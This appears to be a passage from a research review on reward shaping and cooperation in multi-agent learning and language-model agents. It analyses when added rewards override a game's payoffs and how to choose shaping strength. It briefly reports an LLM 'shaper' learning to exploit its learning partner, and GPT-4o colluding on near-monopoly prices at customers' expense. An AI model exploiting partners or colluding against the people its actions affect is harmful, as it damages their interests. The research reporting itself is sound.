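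In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of self-play reward to neural-network learners under uncertainty about how well the learners' interests were aligned. The reward increased cooperation both in dilemmas and in games where cooperating was best for everyone. In one of their competitive games, two defectors earn 4 each and two cooperators earn 2 each. A self-play reward favours defection in that game, while a large fixed bonus would reward cooperation that hurts both players.

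Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, placed agents on a grid and trained them on a weighted average of game payoff and reputation, scaled from 0 to 1. Cooperation generally rose with the weight on reputation, even up to 1. Each agent's reputation rose by 0.01 when it cooperated and fell by 0.01 when it defected, so the added reward always depended on the latest move. The benefit still disappeared when the learning rate was close to zero or the discount factor was close to 1. In both cases the agents had the same incentive in principle but failed to learn from it.

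### How learning loses the signal

A shared reward can make cooperation dominant while making the benefit of cooperating hard to detect. Suppose n players split into pairs, play the running game with random moves, and all train on the group's average payoff. A player who cooperates raises that average by 2/n, while the other players' moves make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/n.

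| Players sharing the reward | Gain from cooperating | Fluctuation caused by others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Cooperation is dominant in every row, but a learner needs about nine times as many trials to detect its benefit with ten players as with two, and about a hundred times as many with a hundred players. The agent has to work out how much of the reward its own action caused, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that, for this reason, prosocial rewards can slow learning when an agent has little influence on what others earn.

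Training can fail even with only two agents. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) used a method called QMIX to train a pair of agents on their total reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the running game. Cooperating always raises that total by 2, yet the agents did not reach the best outcome. The incentives cannot explain this, so the cause must be how the method learned or explored.

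Agents may also stop exploring once an added term reliably rewards them. For example, a Q-learner with no memory might get a bonus of 5 for cooperating in a version of the running game where T is 12. Against a cooperator, it then earns 8 for cooperating and 12 for defecting. If it settles on cooperation before it has tried defecting, its estimate for defecting is still zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight on future rewards, it has to defect about 110 times before that estimate passes 8. If it picks a random move in a tenth of rounds, this takes about 2,200 rounds. An experimenter who stopped sooner would see steady cooperation in a game where defecting is the best reply.

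Noise can increase cooperation. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Barfuss and Meylahn in which the random fluctuations of learning from small batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Martucci and colleagues show that the learning rate alone can change which equilibrium agents reach. Their agents remember one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both the grim strategy and constant defection can be equilibria. After each batch of play, an agent moves its estimates part of the way towards newly learned values. It switches to an action sooner when the new values favour that action by a wider margin. With small steps, these margins determine the order in which agents change their behaviour, and so which equilibrium they approach. Reducing the learning rate led to more cooperation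 in some settings and more defection in others, although the equilibria stayed the same. An experiment that compares shaped and unshaped agents therefore needs to keep the learning rate fixed, or test several.

### Influencing how a partner learns

When choosing what to do, an opponent-shaping agent considers how its partner will learn from its behaviour. Unlike reward shaping, opponent shaping does not require an added reward, so the agent can train only on its own base payoffs.

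Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, try to move agents into a better basin by adding two corrections to the ordinary policy-gradient update, without changing the rewards. One correction estimates how an agent's present policy affects its own later learning, and the other estimates how it affects its partner's. In a stag hunt, the share of starting policies that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative runs rose from 8% to 37%. The correction for the partner's learning produced nearly all of this gain, since agents with only the other correction did no better than ordinary learners.

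A correction that stays on can make learning settle at a point that is no longer an equilibrium of the base game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose "shape-then-cool", which uses the correction to steer learning into the right basin of attraction and then fades it out. In the stag hunt, 42.5% of runs were cooperative with this method and 41.25% with the correction left on, so the shift did no visible harm there. The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In their neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents defected under every method.

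Opponent shaping need not lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the running game's payoffs. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper". Its partner updated its policy after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after every five episodes, to maximise its total payoff across them. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

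The shaper learned to exploit its partner, earning 3.96 per round while the partner earned 0.10. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it again. In a stag hunt, the same method led both agents to cooperate and earn 3.96 each, whereas 90% of pairs of ordinary learners had settled on the worse equilibrium. The shaper gained from a cooperative partner in both games, but it gained from cooperating itself only in the stag hunt.

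Garcia Segura and colleagues also report mutual cooperation in a "cooperative" prisoner's dilemma, where they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper earned 5.88 and the partner 2.86. About half of the shaper's 5.88 was the added reward, and the rest, about 3, was its base payoff.

The change reverses the shaper's main incentive: exploiting a cooperator still gives it 4, but it now earns 6 from mutual cooperation, so its greed falls from 1 to −2. With the original payoffs, opponent shaping led to exploitation, so the result does not show that it makes self-interested agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The added reward does not fully explain the cooperation either, because the partner still gains by defecting in any single round, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. The added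 reward gave the shaper an incentive to seek mutual cooperation, and its influence on the partner's learning led the partner to cooperate.

Paying the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the partner defects, as we would expect when only one player has an other-regarding weight of 1/2.

### Keeping the agent's own reward

Morri and colleagues propose reciprocal Q-augmentation, which also leaves the environment's rewards unchanged. An agent learns a function Q that estimates its own return from each pair of moves. It then evaluates Q with the roles swapped, putting its own move in the partner's place and a prediction of the partner's move in its own. It acts to maximise its own value plus α times the swapped value.

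In a single round of the running game, the swapped value is the partner's payoff, so the threshold for α is 1/3, the same as when the designer adds α times the partner's payoff to the reward. The agent does not need to see its partner's rewards, which is a practical advantage, but it still trains on a changed game.

Two such agents quickly learned to cooperate, but a single one was easy to exploit when its partner was an ordinary learner trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Morri and colleagues therefore added a second policy that subtracts the swapped value to reduce the partner's return. When the partner's moves have earned the agent much less than a cooperative partner's would have, the agent switches to this policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

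With this threat of punishment, the PPO partner learned to cooperate, although its own rewards and learning rule had not changed. The pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The table compares base payoffs per round against ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma. One study used language models and the other used smaller networks, so small differences between their results are weak evidence that one method is better.

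| Agent | Its payoff | Partner's payoff | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent shaper, original payoffs | 3.96 | 0.10 | 4.06 |
| Opponent shaper, 3 added for mutual cooperation | about 3 | 2.86 | about 5.9 |
| Q-augmentation, cooperative policy only | 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Q-augmentation with switching | about 3 | about 3 | 5.99 |

Punishment was less useful in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where coordination matters more than avoiding exploitation. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14, compared with 16 for a PPO learner and a switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner and an agent that had only the cooperative policy. The results varied too much between runs to rank the methods firmly. The switching agent fired its beam at its partner far more often, and its partner cleaned more but couldn't clean while stunned.

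## What a cooperation rate shows when the added term is large

Agents with a bonus of 5 for cooperating in the running game usually end up cooperating in nearly every round. They would do the same with almost any other payoffs of similar size, so their cooperation is poor evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. A result is evidence about a dilemma only if different payoffs could have changed it.
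2. Above the override threshold, cooperating is the best action in every base game within the stated payoff range.
3. Agents that have finished learning take their best action.

If all three conditions hold, agents trained above the threshold cooperate whatever the game's payoffs, so a high cooperation rate is not evidence that they overcame a dilemma. It does show that the optimiser works, because the agents found the action with the highest reward in training and kept choosing it.

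Suppose an observer doesn't know whether an agent trained on the running game or on a harmless game in which cooperating always yields 1 more than defecting. The agent chooses at random in a tenth of rounds and takes its best action in the rest. Without a bonus, it cooperates in 5% of rounds in the running game and 95% in the harmless one, so seeing it cooperate once multiplies by 19 the odds that it trained on the harmless game. With a bonus of 5, it cooperates in 95% of rounds in both games, so the odds stay the same however long the observer watches.

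Real agents may not have finished learning, and the payoffs can still affect how fast they learn, even if they no longer affect what they eventually learn to do. With a bonus of 5, cooperating yields 4 more than defecting in the running game, but only 1 more in a game where defectors always get 4 and cooperators always get 0. Noisy learners would probably take longer to settle on cooperation in the second game.

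### A requirement from experimental economics

Economists who pay people to play games have a similar problem. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, assumes that people prefer more money to less when the options are otherwise the same. An experimenter can then control what people value in the laboratory by paying them for it. This control weakens if they find the task tiring, enjoy the game for its own sake or care about what others earn. Experimenters therefore try to make the payment large relative to the complexity of the task and usually keep each person's payments private to limit altruism and envy. Economists now call the requirement that payments outweigh other motives "dominance", which is unrelated to dominant actions.

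In a shaped experiment, the base payoffs correspond to the money and the shaping term to the other motives, so a large term violates the requirement that the money outweigh those motives. Arguably, the agents' whole trained reward corresponds to the money, because they have no other motive. That would give the experimenter perfect control over incentives in the shaped game, not the original one. An experiment with a bonus of 5 is a well-controlled study of a game in which cooperating is dominant, and it doesn't test behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma.

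In Smith's own market experiments, traders received a small added reward, a commission of 5 cents per trade on top of their profit, when the price was around $3. The commission compensated them for the effort of trading and was too small to affect the price much. With a $3 commission, traders would have gained overall even from trades made at a heavy loss, and little could have been learned about supply and demand from the prices.

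Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, adds that any test of a theory also relies on background assumptions, including that the payoffs are adequate. Agents that get a large bonus for cooperating violate the prediction that players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but only because the game's payoffs were too small relative to the bonus to matter. A researcher who adds a shaping term knows its size and can check before training whether it outweighs the game's payoffs, whereas an economist has to guess at people's private motives.

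### The added term as a preference

Some would reply that the shaping term is simply what the agent wants. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, note that a term that depends on other players' rewards is equivalent to a preference about how those players fare. We don't call a parent's sacrifice for a child fake just because the parent's love is strong, so discounting an agent's cooperation because its preference is strong seems arbitrary.

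Agents don't face a dilemma when the reward they are trained on makes cooperation dominant, just as a parent who would rather feed the child than eat doesn't face one. The agents' cooperation is still real, and researchers can reasonably study what agents with a given preference do. But this behaviour can't show how agents that are tempted to defect come to cooperate.

The reply also works better for some terms than for others. In the running game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. An agent with an other-regarding weight of 1/2 cooperates, but it would defect if the partner gained only 0.5. An agent with a bonus of 5 for cooperating would cooperate in both cases, and even if cooperating harmed the partner. It prefers a particular move and is indifferent to the partner's welfare, so its cooperation is not evidence of altruism.

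### When cooperation is the goal

A designer may simply want agents to cooperate, however strong the temptation to defect, and have no interest in measuring anything. Engineers put guards on saws for a similar reason, so that safety doesn't depend on how hurried the operator is. Without such a safeguard, cooperation can be unreliable. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine language models play repeated dilemmas in which defecting meant, for example, violating users' privacy. The models' average cooperation ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%, and none cooperated consistently.

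A large added term makes agents cooperate whatever the game's payoffs. That is a good reason to use one if cooperation is desirable in every game the agents will meet, but sometimes it isn't. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) let language models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the unmodified GPT-4o model set prices close to the monopoly level, so the sellers were cooperating at their customers' expense. One of Lu and colleagues' design goals is for agents to adapt appropriately when payoffs change, and an overriding term removes that adaptation. A designer who uses such a term therefore has to establish separately that cooperation is worth having.

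### When cooperation is hard to learn

A high score under a strong shaping term can show that agents learned something difficult, because in games played over many steps, agents can fail to cooperate even when all their incentives favor it. In the harder version of Clean Up, for instance, pairs trained on their average reward collected far fewer apples than pairs with a combined preference for altruism and fairness. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, one agent must learn to signal which fruit it can digest, and another must learn to respond.

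When the added term is large, agents that learn to cooperate have solved a problem of exploration and coordination, which they would also face in a team with no temptation to defect. Researchers can separate this problem from the incentive problem by training the same algorithm on the group's total reward as a control. If these agents also fail, greed and fear can't be the only obstacles. If they succeed where selfish agents fail, incentives are probably part of the problem, and how much of the gap a shaping term closes becomes informative. The control is imperfect in large groups, where a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to detect the effect of its own actions.

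### Testing the response to payoffs

Researchers can check whether the payoffs still matter by keeping the shaping term fixed, changing the payoffs and training again. Experiments on people provide a benchmark. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people each play one round with a stranger for real dollars. They set P = 2, T = 7 and S = 1, and varied the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, between groups. The table compares the cooperation rates they found with those that game theory predicts for players with a bonus for cooperating.

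| R | Greed (T − R) | People | Bonus of 0 | Bonus of 1.5 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 23% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 34% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 51% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 60% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With a bonus of 1.5, a player facing a defector gets 2.5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Against a cooperator, the player gets R + 1.5 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. Defecting on a cooperator is therefore still better when R is 3, 4 or 5, and the shaped game is chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, both players cooperate with the same probability y, which makes the two moves equally good:

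y(R + 1.5) + (1 − y) × 2.5 = 7y + 2(1 − y), so y = 0.5 / (6 − R)

When R is 6, cooperating is dominant and the predicted rate jumps to 100%.

With no bonus, defection is dominant in all four games, so the cooperation rate is 0% whether greed is 1 or 4. With a bonus of 5, the rate is 100% in all four. Neither rate shows how the games' payoffs differ. The bonus produces full cooperation even when R is 3, although the pair's total game payoff would then be higher if one player defected (8) than if both cooperated (6).

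People's cooperation rose steadily with R, and no single bonus reproduces all four rates. A bonus of about 1.7 fits the first two and 1.5 fits the third, but any bonus above 1 predicts 100% for the fourth. The ratio (R − P)/(T − S), which Rapoport proposed in 1967 as an influence on cooperation, comes closer, with values of 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. The comparison shows one way behaviour can respond to payoffs, but it doesn't mean that artificial agents should cooperate at human rates.

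How much people respond to payoffs is also not a measure of their altruism. Participants in the study expected more cooperation from others when R was higher, and cooperators expected more than defectors did. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* argues that cooperation can depend on such beliefs as well as on preferences, so rates may differ between two situations even if people are equally altruistic in both.

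Varying R alone does not identify the shaping term either. In these four games, an other-regarding weight of 1/4 gives the same predictions as a bonus of 1.5, because it shifts the comparison between the two moves by a quarter of T − S, which is 1.5. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 would separate the two, because agents with the bonus would then always defect, while agents with the weight would behave as before.

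Researchers can vary the other payoffs too. Charness and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which greed and fear both affected cooperation, and one in which people cooperated more when mutual defection paid less. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) call knowledge of how payoffs affect human cooperation "incomplete" in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

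The predictions in the table apply to a large population whose members meet at random, as in the human study. If the same two learners keep meeting, they will probably settle on an equilibrium of chicken in which one cooperates and the other defects. The average cooperation rate is then 50% whether R is 3, 4 or 5, even though the payoffs still matter to both players. Reporting how often each combination of moves occurs would distinguish this case from one in which every agent cooperates half the time.

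### Base payoffs and unshaped partners

In the running game, two agents with a bonus of 5 would each receive a trained reward of 8 for mutual cooperation, of which only 3 comes from the base game. Scoring agents on base payoffs alone removes this inflation and can show when the bonus leaves them worse off. In the game where cooperators always get 0 and defectors always get 4, the same agents would each receive a trained reward of 5 for cooperating, but their base payoffs would be 0 instead of the 4 they would get by defecting.

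However, base payoffs can't show whether the added term overrode the game. In the running game, agents with a bonus of 5 earn a base payoff of 3 each, but so do agents with an other-regarding weight of 1/2, even though they still respond to the game's payoffs.

Backmann and colleagues report cooperation and payoffs separately, which is good practice, but their payoff score adds almost no information. It compares what a model earned in each round with the best and worst it could have earned against the same move by its partner. Defecting always scores highest and full cooperation always scores lowest, so the score is roughly 100% minus the cooperation rate. The total of both players' payoffs would show whether cooperation benefited the pair.

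Researchers can also test agents with partners that received no shaping. A partner that always cooperates tests the agent's response to greed, and one that always defects tests its response to fear. In the running example, an agent with a bonus of 5 would cooperate with both partners, while an agent that reciprocates would cooperate only with the one that always cooperates.

Backmann and colleagues used these two fixed partners and compared moral framings with a neutral description of the same kinds of game. A framing in a prompt can add a motive similar to the one a reward adds, but its strength is unknown. The table gives averages over both partners for four of the nine models.

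| Model | Cooperation: neutral / moral framing | Matches partner's last move: neutral / moral framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% / 76% | 44% / 53% |
| GPT-4o | 20% / 68% | 65% / 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% / 56% | 76% / 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% / 8% | 50% / 56% |

A model whose moves did not depend on its partner's would match the partner's last move about half the time. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most under the moral framings, but it cooperated almost as often with a partner that always defected as with one that always cooperated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated less often overall, and was much more likely to cooperate with a cooperative partner. Ranking the models by cooperation rate alone would have placed GPT-4o-mini higher and hidden this difference.

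### Raising the cost of helping

Mao and colleagues propose judging an agent's motives by how it responds when a good act requires more sacrifice. They compare two volunteers at a charity, one of whom wants to impress a date. If the date leaves and that volunteer goes home while the other keeps working, we learn something about why each came.

In their simulated world, a tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent can reach only the shrubs, often fails to grasp the fruit, and digests only the yellow kind. The tall agent can't tell the colours apart. Helping therefore takes three steps: the short agent tries and fails to grasp a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent picks it up and eats it.

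The researchers made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, since the tall agent can't eat while crossing it. The agents trained with deserts of up to 15 cells and then faced deserts of up to 20, including widths they had not seen in training. The tall agent's shaping term was a penalty for being ahead of the short agent, with a coefficient β of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

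The agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the agent with β = 0.5 as the desert grew, and the agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping once the cost of helping rose. Helping declined with cost, so the payoffs still mattered. Even modest coefficients can produce large penalties because the penalty again applies to running totals, which here keep 97.5% of their value per step. If the tall agent stays ahead, one extra fruit leads to total penalties of up to 10 at the weakest setting and 30 at the strongest, before discounting. The agent can reduce these penalties by helping or by eating less, which may be why even a large term didn't guarantee help.

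Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' moral motives. An agent may keep helping at high cost because it is inflexible about everything, so they also require evidence that it responds to cost when an act is morally neutral. They did not test for this, and they doubt that their agents would have behaved differently if the short agent had been absent.

This test is in tension with the payoff-response test. Mao and colleagues treat insensitivity to cost as a sign of moral motivation, but an overriding bonus also makes an agent insensitive to cost. Varying the partner's gain would expose the bonus. The control with neutral acts would not, because an agent rewarded only for cooperating can respond normally to the cost of other acts. In the table, cooperating costs one player the first amount and gives the partner the second.

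| Cost | Partner's gain | Agent with a bonus of 5 | Agent with w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 4 | 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | 0 | cooperates | defects |
| 6 | 10 | defects | cooperates |

If researchers raised only the cost of cooperating from 1 to 4, the agent with the bonus would look more moral than the agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own. But the agent with the bonus still gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate when its partner gains nothing.

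### Inferring altruism from behaviour

Researchers can also infer what agents value from what they do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) assumes that each agent maximises its own reward plus α times the average of the others' rewards. The rewards and α are both unknown, and many combinations of them can fit the same behaviour. An agent that cooperates in the running game might have an α above 1/3, or it might be selfish with a bonus above 1.

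Observing a single group generally doesn't resolve this. Even if the observer knows α, the agents' own rewards could include any potential-based term, because such terms don't change behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover α exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant, by watching each agent in two groups that behave differently enough. A wrong explanation of an agent's behaviour may fit one group but will then fail in the other.

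In randomly generated three-player games, the best method tested estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when it used four groups and 0.352 when it used one, with the same total amount of data. Random guessing scores 1 on this scale. In a simulated kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs working in pairs, the error was 0.008 with three groups and 0.076 with one.

If researchers applied this method to shaped agents, a bonus for cooperating should show up as part of an agent's own reward, and concern for the partner as α. But Villin and Dimitrakakis tested only simulated agents whose rewards had the assumed form and who knew one another's rewards. A very large bonus would also make defections so rare that an observer would need an enormous amount of data to estimate anything from them. For example, if each extra unit of reward for an action multiplies the odds of choosing it by 7.4, an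 agent with a bonus of 5 in the running game would defect about once in 3,000 rounds.

### Transfer to new games

An agent that has learned a general principle should apply it in games it hasn't trained on. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, mainly against a partner playing tit-for-tat. The prompt gave the game's payoffs and both players' previous moves, labelled the two moves "action1" and "action2", and never mentioned cooperation. The researchers compared four rewards, each with an added penalty of 6 for an answer that named neither move.

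| Reward | Definition | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | own payoff | defects |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting on a partner who just cooperated, otherwise 0 | almost never breaks the norm, and mostly cooperates |
| Utilitarian | sum of both payoffs | cooperates |
| Game + Deontological | own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm | cooperates about half the time, but avoids breaking the norm |

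As with the earlier moral agents, the size of the deontological penalty affects the best action only when the penalty is added to the payoffs. In that case, a penalty of 3, though below the override threshold of 4, makes cooperating better after the partner has cooperated, while defecting is still better after the partner has defected. The mixed behaviour of the model with this combined reward is consistent with that calculation.

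Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in five games with new names for the moves, against a partner that moved at random. The games were the original prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (in which players want to match moves but prefer different matches) and "defective coordination" (in which each player gets 4 for mutual defection, 1 for mutual cooperation and nothing for a mismatch). They measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward available to the model and the moral reward it obtained.

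Models trained with the deontological penalty had very low regret, measured by their own norm, in all five games. They almost never defected on a partner who had just cooperated, and mostly defected on one who had just defected. But this norm doesn't depend on the payoffs, so following it in a game with a new payoff table doesn't show that the model used the new payoffs.

The utilitarian reward does depend on the payoffs. The next table gives the pair's average total for each move against a random partner, calculated from the payoffs Tennant and colleagues used.

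| Game | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games. In four of them, a high cooperation rate doesn't distinguish a utilitarian from a model that always cooperates. In the fifth, defective coordination, a utilitarian would do better by defecting against this partner, and the model's cooperation gave up three quarters of the achievable total.

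The utilitarian reward doesn't override the base payoffs, yet training on it produced a model that ignored them. Cooperating raises the pair's total by 2 in the running game whatever the partner does, so the model never needed to use the payoffs during training. Tennant and colleagues likewise suggest that the model learned a bias towards cooperation because it trained on a game where mutual cooperation is best. Calculating an override threshold from the reward is therefore not enough to show that a trained agent responds to payoffs.

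A further test showed how strongly the models relied on the names of the moves. When the researchers brought back the original names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model, which was trained on its own payoffs, appeared very moral, and the models trained on moral rewards appeared worse. The selfish model had learned to choose "action2", which meant defecting in training but cooperating in this test. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish model look more cooperative than the moral ones, even with new names for the moves.

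## Choosing the shaping strength

Researchers who choose a shaping strength only by the cooperation rate it produces will tend to pick one that outweighs the game's payoffs, because agents usually cooperate more reliably with a large bonus than with one just above the equilibrium threshold. Other ways of choosing differ in what the designer has to know and in how much of the base game they preserve.

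| How to choose the strength | What the designer needs | What remains of the base game |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the minimum | the payoff table | as much as cooperation allows |
| Measure the minimum | a simulator and many training runs | roughly the same, for one kind of learner |
| Let the agents learn it | limits or learning rates for the incentives | changes during training |
| Fit it to people | human data from a matching task | depends on the data |
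| Fade it to zero | a schedule | everything, by the end |

### Calculating the minimum

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises has the highest possible total payoff. In the running game, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6α for cooperating and 4 + 4α for defecting. The two are equal when α is 1/2, which is the game's selfishness level.

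Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) start from a contract in which each player keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share players can keep while cooperation is still dominant. Defecting in the running game raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3, so under the contract a defector gains s and loses 3(1 − s). Players are indifferent when these are equal, at s = 3/4, and cooperation is dominant if they keep any less.

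Both results correspond to an other-regarding weight w of 1/4. Apt and Schäfer's formula multiplies a player's own payoff by 1 + α and the partner's by α, so w = α/(1 + 2α), which is 1/4 when α = 0.5. In the two-player contract, w = 1 − s.

The two measures agree here because fear is no larger than greed. In other games they can differ:

| Game | Selfishness level | As w | Self-interest level | As w |
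|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Running game with P = 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The selfishness level depends on greed but not on fear. It is zero in the stag hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but players can still get stuck in mutual defection. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives the formula (T − R)/(2R − T), which is correct when S is 0. It also proves that a prisoner's dilemma shaped at exactly this level becomes a stag hunt if fear is larger than greed, as in the second row. A designer who wants agents to escape mutual defection therefore needs the self-interest level.

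Group size can move the minimum shaping strength in either direction. Suppose each cooperator pays 1 and gives 3 to every other player. Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a selfishness level of 1/2 for two players and 1/26 for ten, because each act of cooperation helps more people in the larger group. If each cooperator instead splits the 3 between two partners rather than giving it all to one, the self-interest level falls from 3/4 to 3/5. It is also 3/5 when three players form a circle and each cooperator gives the whole 3 to one neighbour. Willis and colleagues show that players in the circle can keep 3/4 if each shares only with the player whose move affects it.

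In some games, such as Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, no finite α is enough. Players in that game choose how much of a shared resource to use. When total use is at the level best for the group, a player who takes slightly more gains noticeably while the group loses almost nothing.

A designer can also change individual payoffs. In *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs*, Eshoa and Zomorrodi (2024) use an optimisation program to find the smallest total change that makes one outcome an equilibrium and stops another from being one. Their prisoner's dilemma is the running game with 4 subtracted from every payoff. They kept the payoffs for mutual defection fixed and found eight solutions.

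One of the schemes with the smallest total change gives both players 1.01 more for mutual cooperation and gives one of them 1.01 more for cooperating with a defector. These changes add up to 3.03, whereas a bonus of 1.01 for all cooperation changes four payoffs and adds up to 4.04. Under the smaller scheme, cooperation is dominant for only one player, but the other's best reply is to cooperate too, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The method covers one-shot games and equilibria in which players don't randomise. A margin of 0.01 is enough in theory, but a noisy learner could hardly detect it.

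Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, do include noise. In their model, players tend to copy others who earn more, and an institution pays every cooperator an amount θ. To reach a long-run cooperation rate of ω, it must pay at least

θ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1)) − Δ

Here N is the population size, β is how strongly payoffs influence copying, and Δ is the average payoff advantage of cooperators over defectors, which is negative in a prisoner's dilemma. With the running example's payoffs, Δ is −(N + 2)/(N − 1). For a target of 90% and β = 1, the payment is 1.58 in a population of 10 and 1.05 in a population of 100, and it approaches 1 as the population grows. If β is 0.1, a population of 10 needs a payment of 3.77, close to the override threshold of 4. The minimum payment for noisy learners can therefore be far above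 the equilibrium threshold.

Calculation also becomes difficult in larger games. In *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, Najib and Perelli (2024) study whether payments that depend on the history of play and come from a limited budget can improve the best or the worst equilibrium by a given amount. Both problems are NP-hard or coNP-hard, so no known method solves them efficiently in every case.

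### Measuring the minimum

Games such as Clean Up have no small payoff table to put into these formulas. For two-player games of this kind, Roesch and colleagues define the selfishness level as the highest level in any situation that is itself a dilemma. They could not calculate it for Clean Up and Harvest, so they set α by hand and report good results at 100. At that value, an agent's own reward has a weight of 101 and every other agent's has a weight of 100, which is almost a full team reward. The experiment therefore shows that nearly complete sharing helps, but it does not identify the smallest α that would have been enough.

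In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the minimum by training agents. The agents played Commons Harvest and Clean Up in groups of seven and Externality Mushrooms in groups of five. Each agent trained its own neural network with PPO. The researchers tuned the learning settings on single-player versions of the games, where a higher reward can only mean better play.

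In pretraining, one agent learned the game alone, and the researchers then added the others one at a time. Every agent kept all of its own reward. In Commons Harvest, all five runs sustained good harvests with two to four agents, but harvests collapsed with five to seven. An agent that picks an apple gets the full reward for it but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and its share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

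The agents then continued training from these selfish policies while the researchers lowered the share s in nine stages, each lasting 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. In the first stage, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as each other agent's. In the last, all rewards counted equally, which for seven agents means s = 1/7, or about 0.14. Starting from selfish policies makes cooperation harder to reach, so if the agents still end up cooperating, probably no selfish equilibrium remains for them to settle in.

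For each value of s, the researchers averaged the group's total reward over five runs with different random seeds. They then used Dunnett's test to compare the other values with the one that had the highest average. Their estimate of s* is the largest value that did not do significantly worse than this best value, with a cut-off of p = 0.1. The table shows averages and standard deviations for values near the estimates.

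| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest: total reward | p | Clean Up: total reward | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 ± 231 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 0.01 | 3,646 ± 416 | 0.00 |
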